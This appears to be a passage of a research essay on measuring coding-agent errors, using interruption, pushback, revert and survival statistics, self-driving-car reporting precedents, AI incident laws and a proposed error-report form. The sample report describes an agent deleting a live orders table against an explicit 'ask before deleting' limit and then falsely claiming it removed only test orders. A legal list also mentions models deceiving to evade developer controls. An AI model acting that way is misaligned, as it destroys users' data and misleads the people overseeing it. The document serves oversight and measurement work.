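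The code editor Cursor has a similar check. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 percent of chats that use it have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40 percent of actions blocked. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's. Cursor's check reviews only actions that other rules haven't settled, and Cursor counts an interruption when the software stops to involve the user, while Anthropic's researchers count one when the user stops the agent.

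### Interruptions and experience

A user has to be watching an agent to interrupt it at the right moment. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

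Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Neither explanation implies that the agent makes more mistakes for experienced users.

A company's overall interruption rate can therefore change just because its users gain experience. If new users account for 80 percent of turns and experienced users for the rest, the overall rate is 5.8 percent. If the new users' share falls to 40 percent, the rate rises to 7.4 percent, even if the agent hasn't changed.

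Anthropic also had Claude infer the reasons for 500,000 interruptions from the surrounding conversation. The most common were:

| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
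| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first two reasons suggest that something may have gone wrong, and both also cover cases where the agent made no error. For example, nobody may have given the agent the fact it lacked, or the network may have caused a slow response.

The timing of interruptions also suggests that many are harmless. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7 percent of interrupted turns ended when the agent had just finished a plan and was about to start work, a step that accounts for only 0.1 percent of all tool calls. These users were apparently changing the plan before the agent had edited any code.

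One result fits the idea that people step in less as agents improve. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But an agent can succeed at more hard tasks without making fewer serious errors, and staff may have stepped in less partly because they trusted the agent more.

### Pushback and discarded code

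In the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into commits and users pushed back in 41 percent of turns, figures that Tang and colleagues quote. By September the collection had more than tripled in size, and the figures had risen to 59 and 46 percent. Developers were keeping more of the agents' code but objecting more often, so the two signals now conflicted.

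The survival figure depends on what counts as lost code. Suppose an agent writes 80 lines, replaces 20 of them with 20 better ones, and the developer commits 60 of the final 80. The developer has kept 60 percent of the 100 lines the agent wrote, but 75 percent of the 80 it delivered. The 44 and 59 percent figures use the first method, which Baumann and colleagues call coding efficiency. Agents score lower by this method when they correct their own code. By the second method, the September figure is 65 percent.

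Developers deleted most of the lost code before committing. In a check of 100 such deletions, 92 left no trace in the committed code. This confirms that developers discarded the code, but not that it was faulty, since a developer might delete a temporary test or a feature they no longer wanted. The calculation covers only the 48 percent of sessions in which the researchers could clearly match the agent's work to a commit.

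A high survival rate for the agent's code may even be a bad sign. Developers kept 65 percent of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the committed code, compared with 56 percent when they wrote some of it themselves. But the commits written almost entirely by the agent also had far more new security warnings per line. Baumann and colleagues note that developers may have checked these commits less. If so, the amount of discarded code depends on how carefully developers check it as well as on the agent's mistakes.

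For the pushback figure, a small AI model read each user message and the conversation before it, and counted corrections, rejections (including requests to undo something) and reports that something didn't work. Under its instructions, corrections included changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", which is not evidence that the agent made an error.

The model's labels are also fairly inaccurate. The model correctly told pushback from other messages in 79 of 100 test cases, while two people agreed with each other on 94 percent of the cases they labeled. If the model is equally accurate on the whole collection, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25 percent (if all its mistakes were false alarms) or as high as 67 percent (if they were all misses).

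The rate also varies with the type of work. It reached 74 percent for messages about the visual design of apps, where users can easily see the result and often have strong preferences. An agent could therefore get more pushback after a company starts using it for design, even if its work is as good as before.

Reverted code is harder to count than the other signals from a session. A request for the agent to restore the old version appears in the conversation, but a study based on messages will miss cases where the developer restores it in the editor and continues working.

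### Why project owners reject pull requests

Pull requests are easy to study because public projects keep a permanent record of which ones their owners merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that owners had merged 71 percent of 33,596 pull requests from five agents. The other 29 percent is not an error rate, partly because it includes pull requests that were still open.

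Ehsani and colleagues then examined a sample of rejected pull requests by hand. Alam and colleagues also did this, as did Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*. The third column of the table covers failed tests and builds as well as wrong or incomplete code.

| Study | Rejected pull requests | Visible fault in the agent's work | Most common other finding |
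|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 22% | No meaningful human review (38%) |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | 39% | Another pull request had solved the problem (22%) |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | No visible reason (33%) |

In all three studies, well under half of the rejections had a visible technical cause. The studies sampled from the same dataset, so they are not independent. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found an even lower share, 4.4 percent of 92 rejections. The true shares could be higher, since owners often don't explain their decisions. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear reviewer feedback in 68 percent of 654 cases. It also found that some owners rejected changes because they distrusted AI-written code.

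Rejection rates can give a misleading ranking of agents. In Peralta and colleagues' data, owners rejected 46 percent of the pull requests from the agent Devin and 29 percent of those from OpenAI's Codex. But only 24 percent of Devin's rejections were clear failures by the agent, compared with 48 percent of Codex's. Multiplying these figures gives clear failure rates of about 11 percent for Devin's pull requests and 14 percent for Codex's. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the unexplained rejections could change it, but Devin's much higher rejection rate is poor evidence that it made more mistakes.

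Merge rates also vary by type of task. Ehsani and colleagues found that owners merged 84 percent of agents' documentation changes but only 55 percent of their attempts to make software faster.

An accepted pull request may also contain errors. In 15 percent of the merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues sampled, reviewers had asked for changes or repaired the code themselves. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI agents were the only reviewers of 58 percent of the agent pull requests with a recorded review.

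Human reviewers are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate for all pull requests on AI-assisted pull requests, and to 46 percent of it on other pull requests. Since comments became much rarer on both kinds of code, a drop in complaints about an agent's code may just mean that reviewers are reading less of it.

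### Reverts when output doubles

Reverts seem more reliable because a developer has to decide that a merged change should not stay. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from inside a company. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI in June 2025. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

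Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. reasonably consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss defects and incidents.

The share of reverts could also have stayed flat because people were checking less, since developers can't revert a faulty change until the fault is detected. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

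Customers may still have encountered more faults than before. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so its developers had to undo far more changes even though the share they undid fell slightly. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues had no records showing whether these bugs were new.

Comparisons between agents have further problems. Kraishan found reverts within 90 days for 6.1 percent of merged pull requests from Codex, 14.5 percent from Devin and 11.5 percent from people. The other three agents were close to the human rate. Kraishan searched the history of each pull request's most-changed file for commit messages that mention a revert. This misses bad code that developers rewrite without mentioning a revert, and it could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file.

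In the same study, developers reverted Claude Code's pull requests slightly less often than people's, even though the agent had a higher rate of risky security patterns. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to doubt that a low revert rate indicates secure code.

Researchers can avoid relying on commit messages by tracking how long each line lasts before someone changes it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines in 215 projects. Developers were about 17 percent less likely to change an agent's line than a human-written line that had lasted equally long. The result depended on the agent, the date and the method of comparison. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), examines how such measurement choices determine the result. Long survival doesn't prove that code is good, because lines with security holes can also last if nobody notices the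 holes.

### When users stop watching

Interruptions can fall while harm rises. Suppose a company's staff use an agent for 10,000 turns in January and another 10,000 in June. The agent is equally dangerous in both months, but by June most users have stopped watching it work, so they interrupt it less often and catch fewer of its errors.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions the agent begins | 100 | 100 |
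| Share that users stop in time | 60% | 20% |
| Interruptions that prevent harm | 60 | 20 |
| Other interruptions | 440 | 180 |
| All interruptions | 500 | 200 |
| Dangerous actions completed | 40 | 80 |

The number of harmful actions doubles even though the interruption rate falls from 5 to 2 percent of turns. If a better model began only 70 dangerous actions in June, users would stop 14 of them, and the other 56 would still exceed the number of harmful actions in January.

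Conversely, if users became more skilled and stopped 80 of the 100 dangerous actions, there would be more interruptions than in January but half as much harm. A company can't tell which of these changes is happening from the number of interruptions alone.

A company could measure how closely its staff watch an agent by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous command that can't run, a method suggested by Anthropic's trial. If staff stop 20 percent of the fake commands and also stop 20 real ones, the agent probably began about 100 real ones (20 divided by 0.2), assuming that staff react to both kinds in the same way. Staff may resent being tricked, so the company should tell them that it runs these tests.

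### Testing whether a signal predicts serious errors

A proper test starts with a written plan that specifies the signal, its denominator, the serious errors it should predict, and how soon they should follow. Otherwise the company can try combinations until one appears to work. With seven signals, three denominators and three time periods, about three of the 63 combinations would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance.

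The company then has to link each signal to later errors in the same project, and find those errors independently of the signal, for example through database records or a random sample of sessions. Tang and colleagues found every breakdown in their collection through pushback, so those breakdowns couldn't be used to test pushback as a signal.

Suppose a company has 10,000 projects and marks the 2,000 whose users undo the agent's work most often per session. Over the next three months, it finds serious errors in 20 of the marked projects and 20 of the other 8,000. The rates are 1 percent and 0.25 percent, so a marked project is four times as likely to have a serious error. The company could use the marks to decide which projects to inspect first. But 99 percent of the marked projects had no serious error, and half of the projects with serious errors had not been marked.

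The fourfold difference might also simply reflect heavier use. If the marked projects used the agent for four times as many sessions, their risk per session was about the same as in the others, and the company could have predicted the errors equally well by counting sessions. It should therefore check whether undos improve the prediction after accounting for the amount of use, the type of work and the agent's access to live data.

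Next, the company should apply the same rule, unchanged, to another product and a later period. A signal that identifies risky projects in one month may still be useless for tracking risk over time. For example, if users everywhere pay less attention, undos could fall in every project while the riskiest projects still have the most. A new default, such as Claude Code's automated check, is a good reason to repeat the test.

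Such a test needs a lot of data. At Tang and colleagues' rate of one case of lasting damage per 1,870 sessions, a company would need about 75,000 sessions to observe 40 cases. SWE-chat's almost 18,000 sessions would contain about 10 cases, and its logs don't cover what happened after the code went live. The makers of popular agents have enough sessions, but they would need their customers' help to learn about later damage. A large employer may be better placed because it can have records of both the sessions and the later damage. For example, the company that He and colleagues studied could check whether projects with more reverts or less human review later had serious incidents more often, provided it kept good incident records.

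## Self-driving car reports as a model for agent error reports

For more than a decade, companies that test self-driving cars in the United States have had to report on how those cars behave, so their reports are the closest precedent for agent error reports. California collected reports of disengagements, the moments when the automated system hands over control or a person takes over. The federal government collects crash reports. Disengagement figures proved nearly useless for judging safety, and crash figures became useful mainly when a company also published its mileage.

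### California's disengagement reports

Each company with a California testing permit filed a yearly list of its disengagements and the miles its cars had driven. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. The Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement per 206 miles for 2018 and one per 18,050 miles for 2019, which put it ahead of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. An 88-fold improvement in a year is hard to believe. The 2019 figure also came from only six disengagements, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one per 8,300 miles to one per 49,000 miles.

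Companies also applied different criteria. A takeover counted if the technology failed or if safe operation required it, and each company decided what safe operation required. A company could replay a takeover in simulation and leave it out of the report if the simulated car managed without the takeover. The reports also did not adjust for how difficult the roads were, so a company could improve its figure by testing on wide suburban streets instead of in central San Francisco.

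The worst problem was that the reports gave companies an incentive to test less cautiously. A company that told its test drivers to take over at the first doubt looked less safe than one that told them to wait, although waiting is more dangerous. The number of times people interrupt a coding agent has the same weakness as a measure of safety, because it also depends on how readily they step in.

California has now dropped the measure. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains that disengagement reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no "meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report takeovers that follow a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Under this narrower definition, a company might leave out a takeover in which the system misjudged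 a gap in traffic but was working fully. The new rules, adopted on April 28, 2026, also require data on hard braking, immobilized vehicles and miles traveled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some take effect in stages.

### The federal crash order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, served its crash-reporting order on 108 companies in June 2021, as Inside Global Tech (2021) reported. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving under at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person stays in charge. NHTSA has amended it three times, and the current version took effect in June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out what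 companies must report:

| Deadline | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | A death, a person taken to a hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For automated driving systems, also any crash after which a vehicle is towed |
| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes of automated driving systems with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit something |

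Two details of the order would be useful in error reporting for agents. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so handing control back just before the impact doesn't exempt the company from reporting. A company also has to report as soon as it learns of an alleged crash from any source, including a customer or a newspaper, even if it hasn't verified the allegation.

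The order was still in force in 2026. In May, NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It rejected requests to add mileage, near misses and independent verification, mostly because of the extra burden. NHTSA uses the reports to find defects and can ask for mileage when it investigates a company, so it doesn't consider the order a tool for comparing companies. Outsiders, however, have no other national source for making that comparison.

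### From crash counts to crash rates

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, had to filter these reports extensively before it could calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers removed hundreds of redundant records, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard.

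Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes with no human driver. Waymo had voluntarily published its driverless mileage, about 50 million miles, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Chance variation in the 64 crashes alone gives a range of about 59 to 75 percent, and doubtful judgments about which crashes to include would widen it. Cruise, then a competitor, had 50 qualifying crashes, but nobody could calculate a comparable rate without its mileage.

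*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a journal article by Waymo's own researchers, gives a more detailed comparison. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. Waymo's rates were significantly lower than the human benchmarks for all three. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, the rate of injury crashes was 96 percent lower (95 percent interval: 87 to 99 percent) and the rate of airbag crashes was 91 percent lower (76 to 98 percent).

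In September 2026, Waymo extended its figures to 270 million miles and reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The announcement gives no uncertainty intervals.

Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human driver in these comparisons a "way too low" bar. The human average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a car can beat that average and still be less safe than a careful driver. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Inconsistent judgments about which crashes people report may explain part of that gap.

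None of these results establishes a low death rate. Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate one. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths. If the fleet were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

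Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. If fatal crashes count regardless of fault and this was the only one, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Researchers therefore rely on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are common enough to measure.

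### Incomplete and inconsistent reports

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

The California DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. In a separate criminal case, it admitted filing a false report and paid $500,000. Regulators could correct Cruise's account because there was a video, an injured person and an emergency response. If an agent deletes a company's records and the agent's developer describes only the first half of what happened, regulators may have no other source to check.

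Even honest reports can mislead researchers if companies fill them out differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, combined 3,773 federal filings on automated cars and found several such differences. Waymo entered "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. In the years Jang compared, a researcher who counted only "None" as driverless would have found 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

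Towing is not a good measure of damage either. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. The automated car had usually been hit while standing still, so damage doesn't explain the difference. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. The equivalent for agents might be restoring a backup, which a cautious company may do even after a minor error.

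Written descriptions also left out important facts. Jang used a language model to judge from the descriptions whether each crash was worth reporting to the police. In 46 percent of the crashes where a separate field named a police agency, the model answered no because the description never mentioned the police. An agent error report should therefore have a fixed field for every fact that someone will need to count.

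### What carries over to agents

| For cars | Closest equivalent for agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An airbag deployment | Loss of live data that lasts more than an hour | Only the customer may know |
| Miles driven | Sessions that could cause the error in question | Each kind of error needs its own count |
| Police and insurance records | Database logs and support requests | Private, and often soon deleted |
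| Human crash rates in the same city | Developers' error rates in the same job | Hardly anyone records them |
| The 30-second rule | Including commands that the agent wrote and the user ran | Users copy commands out of the session |
| The car's software version | The agent, model and permission settings | Any of them can change within weeks |

Agents have no unit comparable to the mile. Everyone measures miles the same way, and governments already estimate how far people drive. The mile is still an imperfect unit, since a mile of highway is safer than a mile of downtown traffic.

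The lack of outside records is a more serious problem. A crash on a public road usually involves a stranger, who may call the police or file an insurance claim. Jang cites a study that used liability claims, which don't depend on Waymo's own reports, to compare Waymo with human drivers. Most of the damage that coding agents do stays inside one company, which may prefer to keep it secret. Computer-use agents are a partial exception because they act on other people's websites.

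Too little exposure, the problem RAND identified for self-driving cars, is much less serious for agents. At Tang and colleagues' rate of one case of lasting damage per 1,870 sessions, about 180,000 sessions would produce 96 cases. A product with a million sessions a day would run that many in under five hours, but finding the cases would be harder.

For much rarer errors, collecting enough sessions becomes a problem again. If an agent caused a disaster once in ten million sessions, the same product would need about two and a half years to reach 96 cases, and its maker would have replaced the model several times by then. Waymo's cars also received new software over their 270 million miles, so their combined rate is an average across many versions. If a new agent model comes out every three months, a two-year average may be a poor estimate of the current model's error rate.

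Near misses are easier to report for agents than for cars, so NHTSA's objection to the burden of reporting them is weaker for agents. A car company would have to decide which braking events were near misses, whereas an agent's software can automatically count the destructive commands that a permission setting blocked.

### What AI laws require

Three laws require some AI companies to report serious incidents, but none was designed to measure how often agents make mistakes.

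California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The law lists four kinds:

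- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of conduct
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

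A deleted customer database would almost never qualify as a reportable incident. The loss of Lemkin's 1,206 executive records injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars. Replit probably wouldn't have had to report it anyway, because the law covers companies that train frontier models, not those that build products on them. A deletion at a hospital might qualify if it injured a patient and counted as loss of control. The state will publish anonymized summaries, but the law doesn't require usage totals, so outsiders could count incidents but not calculate a rate.

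New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's law, so developers don't have to report an ordinary database deletion there either. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, and the state will publish annual reports starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

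IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, lists the four items in a New York report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Usage totals are not on the list. But the state's regulator may add reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so it might be able to require usage totals without a new law.

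The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A deleted database could count if a regulator treated the data as property and the harm as serious, but this is unclear from the definition.

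The duty also covers only providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and most coding agents are not high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, so the company that trained an agent's model could report the agent's error to the authorities if it learned of it. Neither duty requires companies to report usage totals.

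Europe's data protection law is more likely to cover the deletion. It treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach, which the organization responsible for the data must report within 72 hours unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The online shop would file the report, but the form may not include a question about whether an agent deleted the data, and the agent's maker may never learn of the deletion.

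### A minimal agent error report

A useful scheme needs a report on each serious error and regular figures on how much people used the agent. The table shows a completed error report for the earlier case in which the shop's agent agreed to ask before deleting anything and then emptied the orders table.

| Field | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
| Report number and related reports | 0417, none |
| Reporter and its role | The startup that makes the agent |
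| Date and versions | Date of the error, with exact agent and model versions |
| Permission settings | Database commands ran without approval |
| Types of error | Destroyed data, exceeded authority, misreport |
| Limit that applied | "Ask before deleting", in the conversation |
| Action and target | One command, live orders table |
| Person's involvement | Present, but did not approve the command |
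| Harm that occurred | Orders unavailable for five minutes |
| Harm without a backup or other safeguard | Permanent loss of 48,210 orders |
| What the agent did and said afterward | Claimed to have removed only test orders |
| Discovery | By the owner, the same day |
| Evidence | Trace saved, deletion confirmed by the database host |

Every field should allow "unknown", so that a missing answer doesn't look like a "no". The form needs related report numbers because the startup, the model's developer and the database host might all report the same deletion. The field for what happened afterward would have made it harder for Cruise to leave out the dragging. A short description can follow, but no important fact should appear only there. The form needs no customer names or database contents.

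The usage statement should cover a fixed period, such as three months, and list separately for each model version:

- sessions, tool calls and users
- irreversible actions, with the rule used to identify them
- sessions in which the agent could change live data
- hours of work without a person watching
- serious errors of each type, including zeros
- how the maker looked for errors, how many sessions it searched, and what share of known errors its method catches

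Makers should file the statement even if they have no errors to report, because an error rate has to include the periods in which nothing went wrong. NHTSA no longer requires monthly reports from companies without crashes, which saves work when the goal is to find defects rather than calculate a rate.

A full report on every error would be too much work. NHTSA estimates two hours per crash report and about 19,200 hours a year for the whole industry. At Tang and colleagues' rate, a product with a million sessions a day would cause about 535 cases of lasting damage each day. At two hours each, reports on all of them would take about 390,000 hours a year, 20 times NHTSA's total. Makers could instead file full reports on permanent losses of live customer data and on a random sample of other lasting damage, and give only totals for the rest. Software could fill in many of the fields from the trace.

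An outside auditor should be able to check the totals against records that the maker doesn't control. Suppose a maker reports 12 deletions of live data in a quarter, across 3 million sessions in which its agent could have caused one, or one deletion per 250,000 sessions. If the auditor surveys a random sample of customers and database hosts and finds that the maker knew of only one in four deletions, the estimate rises to 48, or one per 62,500 sessions.
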